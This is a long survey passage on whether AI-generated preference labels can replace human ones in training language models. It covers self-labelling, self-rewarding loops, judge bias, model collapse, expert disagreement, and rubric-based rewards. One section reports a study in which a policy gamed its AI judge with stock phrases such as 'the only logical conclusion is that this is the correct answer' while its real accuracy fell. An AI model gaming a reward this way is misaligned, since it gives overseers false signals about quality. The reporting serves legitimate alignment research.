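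A harder test used Claude 4 Sonnet and production-grade human labels from Anthropic. The researchers gave the model's pretrained version 5,000 pairs and one sentence of instruction, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", then fitted a reward model to its labels. On RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs, this reward model was less accurate on average than one fitted to 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the collection, most reward models did little better than chance, while the one fitted to human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's own labels were slightly better than the human ones. Human labels therefore helped the stronger model more, although Wen and colleagues expect them to help less once models far surpass people at a task.

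They also trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with each Sonnet reward model. The two scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. This is the best evidence for the second version of the claim, but the results were graded by a reward model built on Claude 4 Opus rather than by people. If that grader had learned from human labels, as "production-grade" suggests, human preference data still influenced the evaluation. Pretraining text from recent years probably also contains many chatbot answers, which carry traces of earlier preference training.

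### Preferences that pretraining cannot supply

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method could not solve. They supposed that people preferred any poem containing the word "sun", but asked the pretrained model only which poem was better. Its labels were no better than random guesses. The method recovers ideas of quality that are already prominent in the pretrained model, so it cannot find an arbitrary preference like this one, however coherent its labels are.

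Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, put this in mathematical form. They treat a complete way of labelling as a hypothesis, and measure how natural it is by the probability $P$ that the pretrained model gives it. With $N$ human labels, the method subtracts from a hypothesis's accuracy on those labels a penalty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log_2 (1/P) + \log_2 e + \log_2 (1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

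where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the resulting guarantee fails. Suppose the pretrained model gives people's true preferences one chance in a million, $N$ is 1,000 and $\delta$ is 5%. The penalty is about 15 percentage points. If the chance is $2^{-200}$, the penalty is 45 points, and bringing it back to 15 takes about 8,900 labels. Human labels are therefore worth most where a preference is odd by the lights of ordinary text. With no labels the formula guarantees nothing, and for that case Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when the method should still work.

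Label-free methods can miss even a common standard when another is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several such methods on Llama 3.1 models, replacing the original coherence method with a related one that needs less compute. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. The researchers also asked for the factual correctness of a set of political claims, but nearly every method's labels tracked the claims' political leaning more closely than their correctness.

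The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic, so a judge that used them would give a developer firm labels on questions where people disagree. Llama 3.1 is an older family and some of the test sets were artificial, so stronger models may do better. But the researchers could detect the failures only because they had the correct labels. A developer without them would see a coherent set of labels and couldn't tell that some were wrong.

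### Models that train on their own verdicts

In these experiments the model labelled a fixed set of examples. Yuan and colleagues went further by having a model repeatedly judge its own answers and learn from the judgments. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers that people had ranked highest. They also trained it on 1,630 model-written examples of judging, selected because their scores matched human rankings.

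In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and the model learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation. The first round of self-training used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

| Stage | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length |
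|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 65.1% | not reported | not reported |
| With judging examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-training | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds of self-training | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

The win rates, as judged by GPT-4, doubled. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the longer answers may explain some of the increase. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and ranked the models in the same order.

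The first column is more relevant to whether a judge can improve itself. The 1,630 judging examples, which had been filtered using human rankings, raised agreement by 13.6 points. Two rounds of self-training then added 1.7 and 1.3 points, gains small enough that they could be chance on a test set of 541 examples. Gains on maths and reasoning were also small, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% during self-training. Yuan and colleagues stopped after these rounds and expect the improvement to saturate.

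The experiment also relied on human input indirectly. Llama 2-Chat, which was trained on human preference data, wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2's comparisons of saved versions of the model determined when training stopped. The experiment shows that a small amount of human judgement can have a large effect, which supports the first version of the claim but is little evidence for or against the second.

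Later methods removed other kinds of human input. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge single steps of mathematical reasoning, where the original method gained least, though it still starts from an annotated set of judging examples. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses neither human-written questions nor reference answers. Related methods reward a model for confidence, or for giving the answer that most of its own attempts reach. Someone still has to choose the kind of problem the model practises on, and rewarding the majority answer also rewards any mistake the model makes most of the time.

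### Removing the answers, and putting one in a hundred back

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* shows most clearly what happens when such a loop runs for a long time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model with no preference training, on grade-school maths. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as in a parallel run that checked each solution against the known answer.

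When they trained further, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions turned into stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or just repeated the final answer. The researchers replaced the single judge with four from different families and averaged their verdicts, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found phrases that fooled most of them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar tendency, and its researchers had to add a rule to their main judge's prompt against score-seeking answers.

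Showing the judge the true answer on 10% of the prompts kept accuracy steady, and 1% prevented most of the damage. The researchers think the few known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. Using the logarithm of the judge's "yes" probability as the reward may also matter. Suppose the judge gives a trick answer a 99% "yes" when it can't see the solution and 0.1% when it can, but gives an honest correct answer 95% either way. With no known answers, the average reward is −0.01 for the trick and −0.05 for the honest answer, so training favors the trick. With 1% known answers, the trick's average reward falls to −0.08, and training favors the honest answer.

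This is encouraging for developers who hope to manage with few human labels. But people still wrote the maths problems, the question put to the judge and the 1% of answers, and a developer needs some known answers to tell when to stop. The gain is also weaker evidence about pretrained judges in general, because Wen and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models had seen common benchmarks in pretraining, to the point that even random rewards raised their scores. Finally, maths problems have one right answer, and the study did not try anchoring a judge of tone or helpfulness, where the anchors would be human labels that contain errors.

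### When judge and policy share their mistakes

Four judges failed together in that experiment, which suggests that they share a weakness. Suppose a policy answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, but makes its errors independently, rejects 16 of the 20 wrong answers. A judge that makes exactly the same errors as the policy accepts all 20 and gives it a perfect score. If the policy occasionally gives the right answer to one of those 20 questions, the judge marks it wrong, and training reinforces the mistake.

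*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Like Cohen's kappa, its measure counts only agreement beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions by chance, so a pair that agrees on 91% scores $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

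They then had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without showing them the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the models' real accuracy, the researchers still found this for all nine judges, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Using a judge from another company therefore helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it is judging.

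Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models grow more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, AI judges whose errors are independent of the policy's will be harder to find. In a separate experiment, strong models learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two models differed more. These results come from 2024 models and exam questions with known answers, so they don't measure whether models share tastes. A judge similar to the policy can still help, since Lee and colleagues improved a policy with a judge from the same checkpoint.

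### Model collapse and preference labels

Drift is related to a better-known problem called model collapse. As Lambert recounts, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that models which train repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data first, and that small errors build up. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse depends on what happens to the original data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, each partly or wholly on text from the one before. The models' error on real stories rose with every generation when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when new text was added to the original stories.

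A simple linear model explains the difference. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten units. If the data accumulates, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ units, so the total is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Accumulation can still degrade a model. In an experiment with pictures of faces, error rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulated synthetic data gave a worse final model than real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. Lambert calls the worry outdated because developers filter their data, mix sources and still include human text.

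Neither side's evidence settles the question for preference labels, because the models in these experiments learned to imitate text and no judge chose between answers. A good judge could make each generation of models better than the last, while a biased one could spoil a policy in a single round. The linear model covers only noise, not the bias an AI judge can add. Keeping the old human labels in the training data takes little effort and is probably wise, but those labels are for answers that earlier models wrote.

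### Old labels and new demands

Defenders of replacement can reply that old human data may still be enough. Pretraining holds a broad record of what people value, a few known answers kept one loop stable, and a developer can write new demands into a constitution. Wen and colleagues propose a similar approach in which people write the principles, the pretrained model labels which answer follows each one better, and people check that the model interprets the principles as intended. Because that check still relies on human judgement, the proposal stops short of the third version of the claim.

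A judge can become outdated because norms, products and model abilities keep changing after its training ends. For example, Bai and colleagues' old harmlessness labels no longer matched their new instructions on evasive replies, and a judge trained only on those labels would probably have kept rewarding evasion. Products have also changed, from short chat answers to programs that work unattended for hours. As models improve, they write kinds of answers that the judge's labellers never compared.

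A written principle can correct the judge once somebody has noticed the change and described it. For broad qualities such as truthfulness, which pretraining text covers well and which change slowly, old data may stay useful for years. A company's own idea of a good answer may be only months old, and there the judge is more like the model that had to guess about poems and the sun. None of these experiments tested a judge on preferences that formed after its training ended, so they don't measure how quickly old labels become outdated.

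## Tests in subjective, specialist and new domains

Critics expect AI feedback to fail as a replacement for human preference data in matters of taste, in specialist work and on tasks too new for the AI judge's training to cover. The judge can fall short of people in these areas for three different reasons, and each has a different consequence for a developer who wants to stop buying human labels.

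- **The judge is wrong.** People who know the field mostly agree with one another, and the judge departs from them. Human labels then hold information that AI labels lack, so the developer needs enough of them to correct the judge or train a better one.
- **People disagree.** Each person may apply a consistent standard, but the standards differ, so no single label is right. An AI judge can often apply any one of these standards once somebody has written it down, but it can't settle which to use. More labels from the same mixture of people won't settle it either.
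- **People can't tell either.** Nobody can see from the answer alone whether it is good. Replacing human labels with AI labels then loses little, but both reward answers that look good. The developer needs other evidence, such as what happened after someone used the answer.

To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know how often people in the relevant group agree, and agreement is often low even among specialists. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects several figures, on scales that, like Cohen's kappa, count only agreement beyond chance. Agreement was 0.40 among seven joke writers rating the funniness of 80 texts, at most 0.22 among seven experts rating the quality of arguments, and 0.17 on average among manuscript reviewers across 48 studies.

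### One buyer's taste

The ground truth about one person's preferences can come only from that person. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), tested whether a model could stand in for individual home buyers. About 100 people who knew Chicago's housing market each compared ten pairs of property descriptions. They saw photographs and basic facts about each property, but not whether an estate agent or a language model had written the text. They picked the description they preferred, said by how much, and gave reasons.

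The dissertation then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate each buyer. The model received the buyer's comments and first few choices, then predicted the remaining choices. It was right 61.6% of the time on average and did better than chance for 79.2% of buyers.

The second figure is weak evidence that some buyers are easy to predict and others hard. If the model made nine predictions for each buyer and had a 61.6% chance of being right on each one, it would be right on more than half for about 77% of buyers by chance alone. The result is therefore consistent with a model that predicts every buyer equally poorly.

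Yang also went through the errors by hand. More than half (56.1%) had no clear explanation. The others had several causes, and they don't all point to a bad judge:

- The model favoured longer descriptions, a familiar bias of AI judges.
- Some buyers commented that the two descriptions made no difference to them, yet chose one with confidence. No labeller could reliably predict such a choice.
- Some buyers acted on preferences they had never stated, or contradicted the ones they had.
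- Some buyers became predictable only after the model had seen many of their choices.
- Some predictions looked random, perhaps because the model knew too little about the buyer.

Buyers also disagreed about length. One praised a description for getting to the point, while another preferred more description for a property of real interest. A judge with one fixed view on length would be wrong about one of them. The dissertation concludes that the simulated buyers may help with early diagnosis but are too inaccurate to replace real buyers.

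GPT-4o-mini is well behind current models, and a later test gave a much better result. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students made 419 comparisons between answers written for a user with a given profile, choosing the more personalised and useful one. The AI judge matched their majority choice 90.14% of the time. However, the students and the judge were both assessing which answer better fitted the same written profile, not using their own taste. Much of what real buyers want isn't written down. Together, the two results suggest that a judge can replace a person's labels to the extent that someone has recorded what the person wants. A stronger model may infer more from the same record, but it can't recover a preference that the record doesn't reflect.

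### Creative writing

For fiction, the result can reverse depending on which group of people serves as the reference. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of university writing programmes, to write short passages in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models did the same task. The writers and 131 lay readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair containing their own work.

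The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted with 20 sample excerpts, whereas the lay readers preferred the AI passages. The lay readers tended to cite flow and clarity, and the writers cited voice, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar split in earlier research: literary experts favoured professional writers over AI in two studies, and ordinary readers favoured AI in two others. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with lay readers would therefore often disagree with professional writers. A developer has to decide whose judgement the model should serve before measuring the judge's accuracy.

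In early 2025, general-purpose AI judges did poorly when measured against professionals. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five datasets of writing preferences and found that leading language models and reward models did little better than chance. The study then trained reward models on human edits, treating the edited text as better than the original. Professionals agreed with the best of these models on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when its scores for the two texts were more than one point apart. Human judgement therefore supplied information about writing quality that the general models lacked.

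Even 66% may be close to the practical limit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* lists agreement scores of 0.27 to 0.39 among experts on seven pass-or-fail tests of fiction, such as pacing and character. If passes and failures were equally common, those scores would mean that two experts agree on roughly 64% to 70% of verdicts. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from disagreement between professionals.

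An AI judge good enough to compare two finished models may still be a poor source of labels for training them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that AI ratings agree well with people's when they are used to rank whole story-writing systems, but that the correlation is only moderate to weak on individual stories. Averaging over many stories hides errors on single ones, but preference training learns from individual pairs of outputs.

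*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) examined what an LLM judge overrates. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B and a group of 115 readers, few of them professional writers, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. The table shows average scores for five of them.

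| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The judge favored AI stories most clearly on novelty, putting them 0.70 points ahead, compared with 0.15 for readers. On overall creativity, its gap of 0.10 was no larger than the readers' gap, but it gave every AI story the top mark. Used as a reward, such scores would not train a policy to favor any of its stories over another. The judge's creativity scores also followed its scores for elaboration, meaning detail and development, more closely than those for any other quality, while readers' creativity scores depended more on novelty, originality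 and surprise.

The weak correlations that Tutone and colleagues found on human stories (0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise) should be read with more caution. Only about two readers rated each story, so the human averages were noisy, which lowers correlations. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and the Italian versions of the human stories were machine translations, so some readers may have rated different wording than the judge did. Neither problem explains why the judge gave AI stories perfect scores.

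AI judges may favor AI prose because the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also teaches it to reward predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this explanation on two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, at stages from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The models' stories became more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories hardly changed when they were asked which of two was better. The estimated increase was under one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

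The researchers also found a different fault. Before trusting a judge, they checked whether it preferred a story to the same words in random order. Both pretrained models passed. When asked which text was "more creative", every version with further training failed, and one chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. All of them passed when asked which was "better". Developers can run this check without human labels because they already know the right answer. Passing shows only that a judge can recognise a story, not that it shares a novelist's taste.

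By October 2026, AI judges had come close to people at labelling the more describable features of stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared labels from people and an AI judge for genre, tone, style, completeness and whether the story followed the prompt. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. The judge had a slight advantage because it was measured against the combined human verdict, which is steadier than any individual's. The labels didn't cover which story was better. The evidence that AI judges fall short of professional writers at deciding that comes mostly from older or smaller models, so it doesn't show how the strongest current judges would do.

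### Values that differ between groups

People can disagree on moral, political and cultural questions no matter how carefully they read. Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset (2024) to record such differences. They collected information about 1,500 people in 75 countries and those people's ratings from about 8,000 live conversations with 21 models. The ranking of the models depended on whose ratings they counted.

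Any pooled set of labels can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 70% of a developer's labellers come from a group in which 80% of people prefer answer 1, and the other 30% come from a group in which only 20% do. Answer 1 gets 62% of the labels. An accurate AI judge would reproduce that 62%, and a policy trained on its labels would favour an answer that 80% of the smaller group like less. Collecting ten times as many human labels from the same mixture would give 62% again. The developer needs to know who gave each label, and must then decide whom the policy should follow.

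An AI judge can add to the problem if it predicts some people less accurately than others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from this possibility. A model reads a profile of each person and estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the person prefers the first of two answers. The developer can afford true labels for only some comparisons, and the method picks those with the highest priority, which is roughly proportional to

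$$w\,\big[\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\mu)\hat p^2\big]\,(U+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

The bracket estimates how wrong the model's label is, using the average prediction $\mu$ of several stronger models in place of the unknown truth. If the model's label is 90% and the stronger models average 90%, the bracket is 0.09. If they average 40%, it is 0.49. The weight $w$ is larger for people whom the developer has chosen to prioritise. The last factor is larger for people whose preferences the labels currently represent badly. $U$ measures how well they are represented, on a scale up to 1. With the settings in the main experiments ($\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\rho=-5$), a person with $U=0.7$ gets about two and a half times the priority of a person with $U=0.9$ for the same estimated error.

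Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the mixed labels. With true labels on 20% of comparisons, the policies recovered 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. These runs used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, so the "true" labels did not come from real people. The method may also miss a group that all the models misjudge in the same way, because the bracket stays small if the stronger models share the weaker model's stereotype, and no labels are then collected from the people concerned.

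The researchers also prove that choosing labels for the highest average quality can leave one group badly served even when the budget could have met everyone's minimum needs. So how the developer divides human labels among groups can matter as much as how many it buys. The method does not set the weights $w$ and $\rho$, and who should choose them remains an open question.

### Psychiatrists who disagree

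Defenders of human labels often argue that an AI judge can't replace specialists. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined whether specialists give a consistent standard. After a joint 90-minute training session, three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on each of the eight factors in a detailed rubric.

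The main measure estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between responses. It was 0.27 for all factors together, and the researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. The lowest value was 0.09, for whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI. The experts also disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses to ADHD, with an average deviation 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale.

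Most of this disagreement was systematic. On the factor about limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while another gave 3, 4 or 5. Interviews showed that the strict rater gave high marks only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater accepted a response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More generally, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and a third stressed cultural context.

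Adding more raters of the same kind would make the average steadier but not right. By the standard formula for combining raters, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take nine such psychiatrists over all factors and 32 for the factor about limits. That average would be a stable compromise between a rule that requires a disclaimer and one that doesn't, and neither psychiatrist would use it.

The study used scores, whereas preference data consists of comparisons, which may produce more agreement. If one rater gives two responses 4 and 5 and a stricter rater gives them 2 and 3, both prefer the second response. The constant difference in strictness lowers measured reliability but doesn't affect the comparison. Comparisons wouldn't help much on the factor about limits, where the strict rater saw almost no difference between responses, and they wouldn't show that this rater found nearly all of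 them inadequate. With only three raters, Jafari and colleagues can show that experts may disagree in this way, but not how common each view is in the profession.

The study included no AI judge, so it doesn't show whether one would have done worse. A model could check for an explicit disclaimer, and could probably apply the lenient rule too, so a developer who had chosen between the rules might need few further human labels on this factor. But an AI judge given only the word "boundaries" would apply some standard of its own, and its consistent ratings would hide the fact that a choice had been made.

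On other questions, the psychiatrists may have been unable to tell whether a response would protect the user. They saw a single response without the user's history, and its effects might take months to appear. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, so even a unanimous panel could be wrong. Although the hurried raters in the reading experiment could have found the truth in the passage with more time, more time with the text might not help the psychiatrists, so a developer would need to follow what happened to users.

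### Tasks without a settled standard

An AI judge bases its verdict on the cases its training covered and any standard in its prompt. If neither covers the task, it has to rely on features that usually accompany good answers, such as fluency, length or a familiar style.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews written by AI agents with human drafts. An uncalibrated Qwen judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the right papers (a correlation of 0.55), where it could look for well-known titles. It struggled to judge whether the evidence supported the claims, how well the review was organised and how useful its research suggestions were. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but the judge rated them far below GPT-5.2 on overall usefulness, with an Elo rating (the scoring system used in chess) of 310 against 2,490.

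A judge's old labels can become outdated, as an example from fiction shows. In earlier comparisons, 28 writers preferred human passages to AI ones about 83% of the time. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, the same writers preferred the AI passages in 62% of cases. A judge that had learned from the earlier comparisons to favour prose that reads as human might then have been right only 38% of the time.

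The reward model trained on edits poorly predicted people's judgments on a standard it had not been built for. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had people label texts as "slop", a recent word for low-quality AI writing. The model's scores correlated only weakly with those labels, at 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for a second set of texts.

A clean test would freeze an AI judge, wait for a new kind of task, and compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who had worked on the task for a while. The evidence above only approximates this. The comparison would also have to account for the task being new to people. Jafari and colleagues point out that psychiatric guidelines address clinicians who treat a patient over time, and give no rule for rating a single chatbot reply. Each of their three experts extended ordinary practice to the new case in a different way. A single AI judge applying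 one rule to all 360 responses would have produced consistent labels, and the developer would have had no sign that other rules were possible.

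## What developers do and what they still pay people for

The companies that train the largest models have the strongest AI judges and the largest bills for human labels, so they would gain the most from dropping human preference data. Their own documents suggest they have not. However, AI judges now make many of the comparisons, and developers increasingly pay people to write the standards those judges apply.

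### What the published recipes disclose

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the model's system card (the safety report published with it), Anthropic trained the model with a mix of RLHF and RLAIF. Anthropic says it gave Claude Opus 4.7 substantial further training toward the values in Claude's constitution, and lists synthetic data from other models among its data sources. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean labels from people or from models.

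The constitution in the 2022 experiment was a short list of principles. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 runs to dozens of pages and mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. So a model makes at least some of the comparisons, using a standard that people wrote.

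Other developers divide the work differently. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes safety training that takes rewards from both a reward model fitted to human preference data and a set of "critics", models prompted to grade answers against written rubrics. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta had annotators choose between two answers, say how strongly they preferred one, and edit the better answer if they could improve it. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward: fixed rules, scores from a model that sees a reference answer, and, where no reference answer exists, scores from a reward model trained on human preference data.

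DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, relied more heavily on AI labels. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1 (2025) on pairs of answers that its earlier model V3 had compared several times each, in random order. Ai2 used GPT-4o to rate the answers for Tülu 3 (2024), an open model whose development Lambert led. These recipes support the first version of the claim, that a developer can complete a good model without buying new human comparisons. They give much weaker support to the second version, because GPT-4o had itself been trained with RLHF.

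These documents describe methods but not proportions, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models. He says in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that academic studies find AI labels perform comparably to human ones, yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. He adds that the advantage may come partly from things other than the labels, such as real users' prompts and indirect signs of their satisfaction. If so, a rival with the same prompts and a good AI judge might do just as well.

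Outsiders can't test this, because they have little comparable data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer had released an open model with fully open human preference data and an account of how it collected them. Contracts with data vendors often forbid publication by default. The largest recent public sets come from Nvidia's HelpSteer project, and the newest of these, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has a little over 40,000 comparisons. Nvidia's researchers trained reward models on it that beat the best earlier results on two standard tests by about ten percentage points, so careful human labels were still worth having in 2025. Many academic comparisons between AI and human labels used older crowdworker data, which may be why AI labels look better in the literature than they do to the laboratories.

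### From comparing answers to writing criteria

OpenAI has published two methods in which a model grades answers against written rules, both for safety. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with human labels. Some annotators had favoured replies to users at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries, and fixing this would have required collecting new labels. The researchers instead broke OpenAI's policy on refusals into short statements, such as "contains a brief apology" or "lectures the user". A model estimates whether each statement is true of an answer, and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the usual reward for helpfulness. People still labelled about 500 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

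*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) goes further by teaching the policy the text of the safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers. A judge model with access to the rules scores the result. OpenAI says this training needed no human-written answers or reasoning, though people had already put their judgement into the rules.

Rubrics apply the same idea to ordinary tasks, with a separate list of criteria for each prompt. Lambert dates their spread to late 2024 and 2025, when AI judges had become good enough to apply them. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers no program can check.

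*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works. For each science question, the researchers gave a strong model the question, a reference answer and a long instruction on how to write a rubric. The instruction asked for 7 to 20 items depending on the difficulty of the question. Each item has a short title, a description of what to look for, a category and a weight. Suppose the question is why ice floats. Four of the items might look like this, with two answers marked against them:

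| Item | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | Essential | 5 | yes | yes |
| Explains that bonds between molecules hold them further apart in ice | Important | 4 | yes | no |
| Mentions a consequence, such as lakes freezing from the top | Optional | 1 | no | yes |
| Claims that ice floats because it is cold | Pitfall | −2 | no | yes |

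An AI judge reads each answer and decides whether each item applies. A simple way to turn these decisions into a reward is to add the weights of the items that apply and divide by the highest possible total, here 10. Answer A gets 0.9 and answer B gets 0.4, and training makes answers like A more likely. A human comparison would have recorded only that A was better. The judge's decisions also identify the missing explanation and the false claim, so the developer can see why an answer scored badly.

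Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical questions this way. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, was more than 25% higher than that of a model trained on a judge's single overall score. The result is encouraging, but HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against rubrics, so the test resembles the training. The study doesn't show that doctors would prefer the answers, or that a model trained on doctors' comparisons would have done worse.

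People do more of the work in HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI built. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria and gave each between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 then checks a model's answers against the criteria. On criteria that physicians had also checked, GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

OpenAI designed HealthBench as an evaluation, but it illustrates why this division of labour appeals to developers who train models. If a developer trained on a set of the same size, 5,000 conversations, and sampled 16 answers to each conversation in each of ten passes, the AI judge would make nearly eight million checks on 800,000 answers. The physicians would write their criteria only once. With pairwise labels, a developer needs new comparisons whenever the policy starts writing different answers, whereas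 a criterion such as "tells the user to call emergency services" applies to any answer.

Developers no longer need people to compare thousands of pairs of answers, and they need people to write fewer ideal answers. In the HealthBench study, physicians could improve on answers from OpenAI's models of September 2024 but not on those from its models of April 2025, at least by the benchmark's own scoring. People still decide what a good answer must contain and how much each part matters, and they check whether the judge applies the criteria as intended. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write the individual rubrics, but people wrote the instruction that defined the categories and weights.

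A rubric can only include what its writer can put into words. Lambert gives an example from another rubric project, written for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules that anyone can check, such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures. Others ask whether the answer is well organised or uses language that "stimulates curiosity". These depend on the judge's own preferences, so any bias toward length or formatting can return through them. An experienced curator's comparison of answers might have captured something about the choice of artefacts that the rubric omits. The professional writers who preferred human prose for its voice and imagery would have similar difficulty writing a rubric for those qualities.

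### The market for human judgement in 2026

Several companies recruit people to write rubrics, prompts and labels for AI developers. The best documented is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 as a hiring service. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, and about 91% came from developers of large models. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Zhidongxi, 2026, in Chinese) takes these figures from a July report by The Information on a financial document. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, which would be roughly $410 million for the six months.

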